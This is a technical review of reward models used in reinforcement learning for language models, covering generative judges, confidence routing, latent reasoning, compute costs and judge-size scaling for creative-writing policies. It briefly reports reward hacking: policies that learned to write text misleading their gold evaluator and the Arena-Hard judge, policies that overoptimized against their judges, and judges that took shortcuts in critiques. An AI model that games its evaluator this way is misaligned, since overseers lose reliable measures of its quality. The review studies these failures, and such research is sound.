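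On new questions, the 1.7B probe scored 0.835 for agreement with GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect. An 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts without this training scored 0.609. GRPO raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643 with rewards from the probe, and to 0.594 with rewards from the 8B judge. The judge took 10.7 times as long as the probe to score the answers.

Most of this advantage probably comes from the training and the faster scoring method. Agreement still rose with the size of the probed model, from 0.793 at 0.6B to 0.864 at 8B. With one pass per criterion and an average of 7.5 criteria per question, scoring a rollout with the 1.7B probe takes about as many operations as one pass through a 13B reward model.

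## Generative reward models: more accuracy for more generated tokens

A distilled reward model is trained to reproduce a large judge's judgments, so it can score a response in a single forward pass. A generative reward model writes an assessment of each response before giving its verdict, and every token of that assessment requires another forward pass during RL.

Generating more tokens can partly substitute for having more parameters. A scalar reward model does the same amount of computation on easy and hard comparisons of the same length. A generative model of the same size can do more computation on the hard ones by writing more, because each token can build on the tokens before it. For instance, it might solve a mathematics problem itself and then check the answer against its own result. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues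 (2025) conclude that generative reward models typically outperform scalar ones built from the same base model on some reasoning tasks, especially at picking the best of several answers. They add that generative models usually take longer.

### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model based on Google's open model Gemma-2-27B and designed to improve with more computation per verdict. Given a prompt and any number of answers, it writes principles (criteria suited to that prompt), then a critique of the answers, and finally a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. One generation can therefore score a group of eight rollouts, while a pairwise judge would need 28 comparisons to cover every pair. Giving the model all the answers at once instead of two at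 a time changed its accuracy by half a point or less.

Writing principles helps only if the principles are good. In a preliminary test on RewardBench's Chat Hard section, the standard instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1 with no principles and 64.0 with principles it wrote itself. It scored 68.0 when the team gave it only those GPT-4o principles that had led to the right verdict. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The team therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better principles.

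Training had two stages. In the first, an older DeepSeek model wrote three judgments for each example. The team threw out judgments with wrong verdicts, and dropped examples the model judged correctly all three times as too easy. For some examples the prompt revealed which answer was best, but the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. This stage used 186,000 judgments and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

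The second stage was GRPO on 237,000 examples, with DeepSeek-GRM as the policy. A judgment received a reward of 1 if the best answer got the highest score with no tie, and −1 otherwise. The run needed a fairly strong KL penalty, because with a weak one the model tended to collapse on some kinds of prompt. Both stages together took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs, or roughly 4,500 GPU-hours.

The reward in the second stage depends only on which answer the model ranks first. When an example has more than two answers, the model gets no signal about how to order the others. This training is enough for choosing the best of several answers, but a policy trained with GRPO learns from every score in the group.

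### Where the written judgment helped

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model from the same Gemma network on compatible data. RMB, the last benchmark in the table, tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

| 27B reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
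| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The scalar model did better on both halves of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 filtered judgments. DeepSeek-GRM's lead on RMB comes from harmlessness, where it ordered 76.1 percent of pairs correctly and the scalar model 51.0 percent. On helpfulness, the scalar model was ahead, 83.0 percent to 80.5 percent.

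The Bradley-Terry model's RewardBench total also looks doubtful. Its four section scores in the paper's appendix average 87.1, and those of another baseline, a scalar model that compares pairs, average 81.7, but the main results give these totals the other way round. If the totals are swapped back, the Bradley-Terry model's overall average is 70.0, the same as for a single judgment from DeepSeek-GRM, and all of the generative model's advantage comes from repeated sampling and filtering.

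DeepSeek-GRM's weakness on checkable answers seems to conflict with the survey's conclusion about reasoning tasks. The length of the reasoning may explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at much greater length, scored 95.6 on RewardBench's reasoning section, compared with 83.8 for DeepSeek-GRM. But R1 scored only 73.3 on safety, compared with 88.0 for DeepSeek-GRM, and its overall score was lower. The team tested R1 on just 300 examples because of the cost. Long reasoning helps on prompts that require working something out, but it may be wasted on others. Where a reference answer exists, providing it takes much less compute than long reasoning. With the correct answer in its prompt, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on the checkable tests rose from 59.8 to 91.6.

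### Voting and filtering

DeepSeek-GRM picks its words partly at random, so it can judge the same answers several times and reach different scores. For $k$ judgments, the final score of answer $i$ is the sum

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is its score in judgment $j$. The team shuffles the answers each time, so that no answer always benefits from its position. A scalar model gains nothing from repetition because it gives the same score every time.

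A single score has only ten possible values, so eight similar rollouts will often tie, and GRPO gives tied rollouts the same advantage. The sum of eight judgments has 73 possible values, which makes ties less likely. Summing also averages out random errors but not systematic ones, which may be why 32 judgments added only 0.6 points on checkable answers.

The paper compares voting with a single randomly sampled judgment, which scored 67.9 on average. Eight votes raised the score to 70.6, and 32 votes raised it to 71.0. But a developer who wants only one judgment can have the model choose the most probable token at every step, which scored 69.9. Compared with that single judgment, eight votes add 0.7 points and 32 votes add 1.1.

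Filtering the judgments raised the average more than voting did. Liu and colleagues trained a second 27B model, a scalar "meta reward model", to predict whether a judgment's verdict is correct. The system keeps the half of the judgments that this model rates highest and adds up their scores. The average rose to 72.0 with eight judgments and 72.8 with 32.

When the system kept only the best-rated judgment out of 32, accuracy on checkable answers rose from 63.2 to 65.2, but the RMB score fell from 70.3 to 65.2. Both changes move toward the scalar model's results, which suggests that the filter may work partly by adding a scalar model's evaluation of the answers to the generative model's.

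### More judgments or more parameters

The team applied the same method to larger models and compared them on RewardBench. These are the scores, with the training each model received:

| Reward model | Training stages | One judgment | 8 judgments | 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | Both | 86.0 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| 27B with filter | Both | – | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| 27B | First only | 84.5 | 85.3 | – |
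| 236B mixture of experts | First only | 85.3 | – | – |
| 671B mixture of experts | First only | 88.4 | – | – |

Liu and colleagues conclude that sampling more can work better than using a larger model, since 32 judgments from the 27B model matched one from the 671B model. But the larger models skipped the RL stage because of limited resources and trained on only 50,000 judgments. Among models that had only the first stage, going from 27B to 671B added 3.9 points, while taking eight judgments added 0.8. The 27B model had an advantage even in that comparison because it had more training data. The results show that a well-trained 27B model with many samples can match a less thoroughly trained 671B model, but not that sampling more works better than using a larger model when training is equal.

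The two options also differ in how much computation and memory they need. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the 671B version, has 37 billion active parameters, so it needs 74 billion operations per token, compared with 54 billion for the dense 27B model. If all judgments are equally long, 32 judgments from the 27B model take about 23 times as many operations as one from the 671B model. But the 671B model's weights take up about 25 times as much memory, 1,342 GB against 54 GB at 16 bits. A developer who is short of GPU memory might therefore prefer repeated sampling, while one with plenty might get the same accuracy with much less computation from the larger model.

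### The price in a training step

The earlier worked example used an 8B policy and 4,000-token rollouts that end in 800-token answers. For a group of eight rollouts on one prompt, generating the rollouts and updating the policy on them takes 2,048 trillion operations. Suppose that each judgment covers all eight answers and is 1,000 tokens long. That length is probably an underestimate, since some generative reward models write that much about two answers.

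| Scoring method, 27B model | Tokens generated | Trillion operations | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0 | 346 | 14% |
| One written judgment | 1,000 | 400 | 16% |
| 8 judgments | 8,000 | 3,197 | 61% |
| 8 judgments with filter | 8,000 | 6,394 | 76% |
| 32 judgments | 32,000 | 12,787 | 86% |

A single judgment needs only 16 percent more operations than scalar scoring, because most of the work in both cases is processing the answers. With eight judgments, the model processes the answers eight times, because each judgment has them in a different order and the model can't reuse its intermediate results. The filter doubles the operations because the second 27B model processes the answers again along with each judgment.

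On the GPU assumed earlier, the scalar model scores the group in about 0.35 seconds. A written judgment takes about 16 seconds because it requires 1,000 passes in a row, each of which fetches 54 GB of weights.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative reward models are much less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which hinders their large-scale use in RL, but argue that eight or so judgments would not add much latency because the GPU can generate them in parallel. This is right for a single group. The GPU fetches the weights once for all eight judgments, so the only large addition is processing the answers seven more times, which takes about 2.5 seconds.

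The argument fails when there is enough work to keep the GPUs busy. With 64 groups in a step, the scoring arithmetic alone would occupy one GPU for about 26 seconds with one judgment per group and about 205 seconds with eight. Generating and updating on the same rollouts takes about 131 seconds of arithmetic. Asynchronous scoring can't hide the work of eight judgments per group, so the developer has to add GPUs or use fewer judgments.

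Longer judgments are harder to speed up than extra votes, because the model has to generate the tokens of one judgment in order. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model from Nvidia that writes its judgment in two turns. The method, called branch-and-rethink, is meant to correct "judgment diffusion", in which a judge comments briefly on every criterion and examines none closely. In the first turn, the model selects a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in two answers. In the second, it examines the answers again for those problems and picks the better one.

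Jiao and colleagues trained 8B and 14B versions with GRPO. The penalty was 10 points for a wrong verdict and 100 for a badly formatted judgment, so the models first had to learn the two-turn format. The team reports the best overall results to date on three benchmarks. In a training loop, the second turn can't begin until the first finishes, so their delays add up. Focusing on a few criteria could offset some of that delay if it keeps each turn short.

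Some developers accept the extra tokens, as Nvidia did with the generative reward model for Nemotron-Cascade 2. Others have looked for ways to generate fewer.

### Sending only uncertain pairs to a slow judge

Many comparisons are easy enough that an immediate verdict is almost always right. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a 14B judge that gives its verdict on a pair of answers, A or B, in a single token and writes an explanation only if it is unsure. The measure of confidence comes from the probabilities of the two possible tokens:

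$$c(x) = \left|\log P(\text{A} \mid x) - \log P(\text{B} \mid x)\right|$$

Here $x$ is the prompt together with both answers. If $c(x)$ is at least 5, the first verdict stands. This threshold requires one verdict to be about 148 times as probable as the other, or 99.3 percent against 0.7. If $c(x)$ is below 5, the model writes a reflection and then gives a final verdict, which may differ from the first. Computing $c(x)$ requires no extra generation because the model has already produced both probabilities.

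To teach the model to change its mind, the team trained it with GRPO on each pair twice, once with A filled in as the first verdict and once with B. Only the final verdict earned a reward. These are the results with the confidence rule, and with reflection switched off or always on:

| 14B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
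| Reflects when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always reflects | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

The confidence rule kept about 70 percent of the benefit of reflection. The 82.9 percent accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the version that always reflects, which saves no tokens. The best scalar model that Zhu and colleagues tested, with 70B parameters, averaged 79.7 percent. They didn't test Skywork-Reward-V2, whose standard 8B model based on Llama 3.1 scored 96.4 on RewardBench without generating any text.

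In the paper's graph of token use, an earlier generative model, RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, generated about 900 tokens per comparison on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. CAMEL was about as accurate or better with one token. It was more accurate with the threshold at 5, and still generated far fewer tokens than RM-R1.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that reflection may matter less than it appears to in the table. Zhu and colleagues trained another version with GRPO but without filling in the first verdict, and gave it twice as many rollouts to make the comparison fair. It averaged 79.2 without reflection and 82.7 when it always reflected. They call the filled-in verdicts crucial, but using them raised the always-reflecting average by only 0.2 points, and the model trained without them gave better immediate verdicts than CAMEL did. A developer could get within 2 points of the average for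 CAMEL's confidence rule with a model that generates no explanation.

These tests used fixed benchmarks. In RL, rollouts from one policy are often close in quality, so a larger share of pairs would fall below the threshold and the savings would shrink. CAMEL also compares two answers at a time, so covering all 28 pairs in a group of eight means processing each answer seven times, even if every verdict takes one token.

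Finally, the step has to wait for its slowest verdict. If 30 percent of pairs need a reflection, independently of one another, the chance that none of the 28 pairs in a group of eight needs one is about 1 in 20,000. So although the confidence rule would reduce the total work considerably, it would hardly ever let a group finish early.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate models. A fast reward model scores the pairs it is confident about, and a strong language model with reasoning judges the rest. On reward-model benchmarks, sending the judge the most uncertain pairs worked significantly better than sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. A stronger judge should raise accuracy however the pairs are chosen, so random selection is the right baseline for measuring how much of the gain comes from the choice of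 pairs. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, the team also tested its method in online RL and reports that the trained policies improved.

The saving depends on how often the system calls the judge. If a judgment costs 50 times as much as a score from the fast model, and 20 percent of pairs go to the judge, the average cost per pair is

$$1 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11$$

times that of a fast score, which is 78 percent less than using the judge for everything. If 60 percent of pairs are uncertain, the cost rises to 31 and the saving falls to 38 percent.

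Either system can miss confident mistakes. A reward model that has learned to prefer long answers may confidently score a padded answer higher, in which case the pair never reaches the judge. RL would then reward the policy for producing such answers. Xu and colleagues want the judge partly because ordinary reward models generalize poorly to unfamiliar answers, but this works only if the uncertainty measure rises on those answers. The gap between two probabilities measures how close a verdict was, and it can be large even for text unlike anything in the network's training data. Sending the judge a small random sample of confident pairs as well would show how often these mistakes occur, with little extra computation.

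### Shortening the reasoning

Another way to generate fewer tokens is to reuse part of the assessment. Liu and colleagues suggest generating the principles for each prompt in advance and storing them. Every rollout for that prompt could use the same principles, even in later passes over the data. This would shorten each judgment and keep the criteria from changing between rollouts, but the principles could no longer be adapted to the answers.

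*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the written assessment. Its model, LatentGRM, compares two answers using a list of criteria that another model has prepared in advance. LatentGRM generates a sequence of vectors, much shorter than the several hundred tokens an ordinary judge would write, and then gives its verdict in words. Each vector is a weighted average of the input vectors for the ten most probable tokens, so a single step can combine several words.

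Training starts from 35,612 written evaluations that average 773 tokens. An encoder compresses each one to about 97 vectors, roughly one for every eight tokens, while a decoder learns to continue the evaluation from the compressed part. The judge then learns to produce such vectors given only the criteria and the two answers. Having the encoder divide the text at the end of a clause or criterion, instead of after every eighth token, raised the average on four tests by 1.8 points.

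The team compared LatentGRM with a judge that writes out its evaluations, using the same 8B starting model and training data. With five votes each, LatentGRM averaged 69.0 on eight benchmarks and the writing judge averaged 68.1. LatentGRM generated about a ninth as many steps and took between a sixth and a seventh of the time. On Chat Hard, LatentGRM took 96 seconds on eight GPUs to judge 912 examples five times each, and the writing judge took 590. When the team forced both judges to generate exactly 50 steps, they took almost the same time, so the saving comes from the shorter sequence. The saving is more predictable than with routing because LatentGRM uses the same decision rule for every pair, regardless of how many comparisons are close.

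An appendix adds a judge that gives its verdict immediately. It had the same starting model, data and criteria as the other two.

| 8B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Precise instruction following | Focus | Average, 5 votes | Average, 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 91.6 | 67.4 | 41.6 | 86.6 | 71.8 | 69.8 |
| Written evaluation | 91.8 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 67.4 |
| LatentGRM | 89.9 | 73.0 | 43.4 | 87.5 | 73.5 | 70.4 |

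The first four score columns are for five votes. With one vote, the immediate verdict beat the written evaluation and came within a point of LatentGRM. The written evaluation, which takes several hundred tokens, clearly helped only on Chat Hard and, with five votes, on precise instructions. The prepared criteria may have made much of the reasoning unnecessary. A developer who can prepare good criteria for every prompt should therefore test an immediate verdict before adding either kind of reasoning.

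LatentGRM also doesn't produce a written judgment that a developer can read to find out why a bad answer scored well. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the vectors back into text. It scored 98.9 out of 100 at recovering whether an answer met each criterion, but this test used vectors that the encoder had made from written evaluations. The vectors that LatentGRM generates on its own have no original text to compare with, so it is harder to know whether a reconstruction is faithful. In a smaller test, feedback reconstructed from these vectors helped another model revise its answers about as well as written feedback did, which suggests that much of the content survives.

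Yuan and colleagues propose using LatentGRM in policy training but haven't done so. The DeepSeek-GRM paper doesn't report policy training with its model either, so the case for both models depends on benchmark accuracy, which was a poor guide to RL results in earlier experiments.

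## Judges from 0.6B to 14B training a creative-writing policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained generative reward models, or judges, of five sizes to compare short stories, then used them to train policies of four sizes. Larger judges generally produced better policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once, but they usually produced worse policies.

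### From Reddit votes to judges

The preference data came from a Reddit forum where users write stories from prompts. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. They required a clear difference in votes and kept only pairs in which the winning story was newer, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often.

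Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold evaluator. It picks a story without reasoning first, and its picks matched the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 other pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories to train the smaller judges. As in the 2022 OpenAI experiments, a policy counts as better if the gold evaluator rates its answers higher.

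The judges are Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, and each size has two versions. The answer-only version was trained on labeled examples to output A or B immediately. The reasoning version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was trained through GRPO with a reward for each correct verdict.

The team chose GRPO because it worked best for the 4B reasoning judge. Without training, this judge agreed with the gold labels 60.0 percent of the time. Imitating the reasoning of Qwen3-32B raised that to 64.7 percent, and GRPO raised it to 83.2 percent. The team also added a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders, but it had essentially no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO cancelled the doubling by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

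### Online DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on pairs of answers without turning the preferences into scores. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The bracket measures how much the policy has shifted toward the preferred answer, compared with the frozen reference model. Suppose it equals 50, which is a small shift per token for a long story. With $\beta = 0.02$, the sigmoid gives 73 percent, so the loss still pushes the policy further. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives 99.3 percent, and the push has almost disappeared. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, much as a weaker KL penalty does in PPO.

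Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models. In online DPO, the current policy writes both answers and a judge picks the winner before each update. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the judge and compared the two methods on summaries. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Human raters preferred the online policy's summaries 64 percent of the time and the offline policy's 8 percent, and the rest were ties.

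In each training step of Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the system dropped pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted. Because DPO uses only which story won, the spread of scores that matters in Razin and colleagues' theory does not affect training here. Judges can differ only in which pairs they get wrong and which pairs get dropped. Some wrong verdicts can change the policy much more than others, so two judges with equal error rates can train different policies.

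### Judges larger than the policy

The team evaluated each policy every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The gold model compared stories from different policies and training steps, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons. These were the six best combinations:

| Policy | Judge | Peak Elo | Average of five best evaluations | Step of peak |
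|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B, answer-only | 1736 | 1645 | 450 |
| 4B | 14B, answer-only | 1719 | 1630 | 430 |
| 4B | 8B, answer-only | 1549 | 1513 | 460 |
| 4B | 8B, reasoning | 1507 | 1488 | 460 |
| 4B | 4B, answer-only | 1488 | 1467 | 420 |
| 4B | 14B, reasoning | 1451 | 1437 | 440 |

With a 4B policy, replacing the 4B answer-only judge with the 14B one raised the peak by 231 points, enough to win about 79 percent of comparisons. So a judge can usefully be several times larger than the policy. Among reasoning judges, the 8B did slightly better than the 14B, but the 56-point difference may be chance because each combination had a single training run.

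A larger policy helped about as much as a larger judge. If each story has 1,000 tokens, generating two stories for one prompt and updating a 4B policy on them takes about 80 trillion operations, including a pass through the reference model. A judge processes both stories twice, which adds 32 trillion operations at 4B and 112 trillion at 14B. The 4B policy with the 14B judge and the 8B policy with the 4B judge each need 192 trillion. The two pairings' peaks were only 17 points apart. But a developer doesn't need the judge after training, and the 4B policy takes half as many operations to use as the 8B policy.

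A formula fitted to all 16 runs in the main comparison gives similar estimates. Using the average of the five best evaluations, doubling the size of an answer-only judge is associated with 136 more Elo points, and doubling the size of the policy with 176 more. For reasoning judges, the figures are 116 and 119. The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, so it describes these runs but can't be relied on to predict larger ones.

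Earlier results also show larger judges producing better policies. Guo and colleagues trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 with judges of three sizes. An automatic evaluator preferred the trained policy over its starting point 82 percent of the time with the smallest judge, 87 percent with the middle one and 95 percent with the largest. They also trained a PaLM 2-S policy, which beat its starting point 77 percent of the time with a judge smaller than the policy and 92 percent with a larger judge, so a smaller judge can improve a policy, but by less. In image generation, *RewardDance* (2025) reports less reward hacking and better images as generative reward models grew from 1B to 26B parameters.

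Static accuracy can fail to show the benefit of a larger judge. Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of answer-only judges on Reddit stories hardly changed with size, and they suggested that a model with 1B or 1.5B parameters would do about as well as a larger one. That may be true for ranking human-written stories, but the Elo results suggest that a model that small would be a much worse choice for training a policy.

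### Higher accuracy, lower-rated policies

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. In RL, though, the answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak, Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
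| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. Averaging each run's five best evaluations gives the same seven wins out of eight. The answer-only judges also generate far fewer tokens per verdict.

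The intervals cover only chance in the comparisons between stories, not the larger uncertainty from training the judges and policies again. Four of the eight settings also share the same two 4B judges, so one unusually good answer-only judge could account for several wins. With the 4B policy, the answer-only judge led at all five judge sizes, which is more convincing evidence, although two of those leads were small.

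The team also trained 4B policies with 4B judges that had not been trained on stories and differed only in whether they reasoned before answering. The reasoning judge did better, with a peak Elo of 542 against 476 for the answer-only judge. After the judges were trained on stories, the order reversed, with 803 for the reasoning judge and 961 for the answer-only one. These four ratings are on their own Elo scale, so they can't be compared with the ratings given earlier. The results suggest that the reversal comes from how the judges were trained, or from the combination of GRPO and reasoning, rather than from reasoning itself.

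Raychev and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which they didn't test. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, so a judge could learn reasoning that leads to the right answer on human-written stories but fails on the policy's stories.

The ratings are also noisy. The policy trained with the untrained reasoning judge was rated 414 at step 450 and 542 at step 460. The highest of 47 evaluations is therefore partly luck, so the average of the best five is a safer figure for comparing runs.

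### Less accurate checkpoints can train better policies

The team also trained policies with versions of the 4B reasoning judge saved at different points in its own training:

| GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate one from step 300. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), an earlier study of scalar and other reward models, found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. The checkpoint experiment shows that accuracy can mislead even when a developer compares two versions of the same judge.

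This experiment was small, with 40,000 prompts instead of the main runs' 90,000, and the paper shows the policies' ratings only as smoothed curves. Still, saving intermediate judges takes little effort, and a developer could try the last two or three in RL if the trial runs are long enough for overoptimization to appear.

### How the policies declined

Policies lost an average of 60 Elo points from peak to final evaluation with answer-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. One 4B policy with a 4B reasoning judge shows the usual pattern of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

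With the 4B reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best at the end of training, but the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, by contrast, a larger policy didn't overoptimize noticeably sooner. Both results could be right, because OpenAI measured progress by KL divergence. If a larger policy moves further from its starting point with each step, it could peak at an earlier step but at a similar KL divergence.

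The answer-only runs may look more stable than they are. The three best runs with a 4B policy and an answer-only judge peaked between steps 420 and 460, just before the end of the main comparison, so they had little time left to decline. Longer runs would show whether answer-only judges prevent overoptimization or only delay it.

In a separate test with an answer-only judge, weakening the regularization by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from below 400 to above 1,100. This result may not hold for other judges or for runs much longer than the test's 260 steps, since the Tulu experiments had found that a weak KL penalty hurt a policy trained with the smaller reward model. The main comparison used $\beta = 0.02$, and the ranking of the judges might change at a lower value, which would let the policy move further.

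### How far the gold ratings can be trusted

The gold model and all the judges are Qwen3 models, and the gold model, like the answer-only judges, answers without reasoning. It could therefore share preferences or blind spots with those judges in particular. If so, part of their advantage would reflect similarity to the gold model instead of better stories.

Raychev and colleagues checked this with a second evaluator, Qwen3-235B-A22B. For two settings with a 4B policy, it compared 40 pairs of stories from the best answer-only and reasoning runs:

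| Judge size | Answer-only wins | Share | Share implied by gold Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 | 42.5% | 69% |
| 14B | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 | 52.5% | 76% |

The second evaluator's overall result is inconclusive about which kind of judge is better, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 63 percent for the answer-only share. But the whole interval lies below the 76 percent that the gold ratings imply, which gives some reason to doubt the size of the advantage. The second evaluator had different instructions from the gold model and was given each pair in only one order. It is also another Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, so it isn't a fully independent check.

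Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result with a different kind of gold model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they used gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, as the gold evaluator and Qwen3 models as judges. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges earned high gold scores. Every policy trained with an answer-only judge, from 1.7B to 14B, eventually overoptimized. Larger answer-only judges delayed the decline in gold score and raised its peak, which supports the size trend.

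Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained may explain much of the conflict. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate the gold model's reasoning, then used GRPO. When they skipped the imitation stage, as Raychev and colleagues did, the reasoning judges failed in much the same way as the answer-only ones. Yet skipping it lowered the 4B judge's agreement with the gold model by less than a point, from 85.9 to 85.1, so a static test would hardly have revealed the problem.

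In both studies, the gold model gave its highest ratings to policies trained by the judges that worked most like it. Raychev and colleagues used a gold model that answers without reasoning first, and it rated policies trained by answer-only judges highest. Liu and colleagues' gold model reasons before it answers, and its top-rated policies were trained by judges that had learned its reasoning. Nobody has tested whether this similarity explains the results. A direct test would rate the same policies with both an answer-only gold model and a reasoning one, preferably from different model families.

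High gold scores also don't guarantee good answers. Liu and colleagues found that their most successful policies had learned to write text that misled the evaluator. The gold model missed this even after the team changed the model's instructions. One 8B policy misled the Arena-Hard judge in the same way and scored 89.6 percent on the benchmark's creative-writing part, ahead of much stronger models.

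Human ratings would be a better test, but Raychev and colleagues collected none. Fein and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their scalar reward model agreed with Reddit votes on 78 percent of pairs of human-written stories. They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories, and asked people to compare the ones the reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt. People chose the higher-ranked story only 56.4 percent of the time. Some of the drop is due to readers disagreeing about fiction, but a reward model that is accurate on human-written stories may be much less accurate on stories written by a model.

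The results may also be specific to fiction. An additional experiment on general instructions used a different evaluator and judges without task-specific training, so it doesn't test the reversal. Reasoning judges might do relatively better on mathematics or factual questions.

### The same opening line

When a 4B policy was trained with a 4B answer-only judge, 94 percent of its stories at the peak began with the same line. Its stories also repeated more lines than those of the corresponding policy trained with a reasoning judge, so the higher-rated policy wrote less varied stories.

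The Elo ratings can't show this because the gold model compares stories one pair at a time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the general problem, in which each output scores well on its own while the outputs become nearly identical. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how post-training narrows the fiction language models write, cites research that attributes such narrowing to annotators' preference for familiar text.

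A larger judge wouldn't necessarily correct the repetition. Once the policy begins almost every story with the same line, both stories in most pairs contain it, so the line can't affect which one wins. The judge also compares only stories written for the same prompt. To discourage the repetition, a developer would have to compare stories across prompts, for example by counting shared opening lines and subtracting a penalty from the reward.
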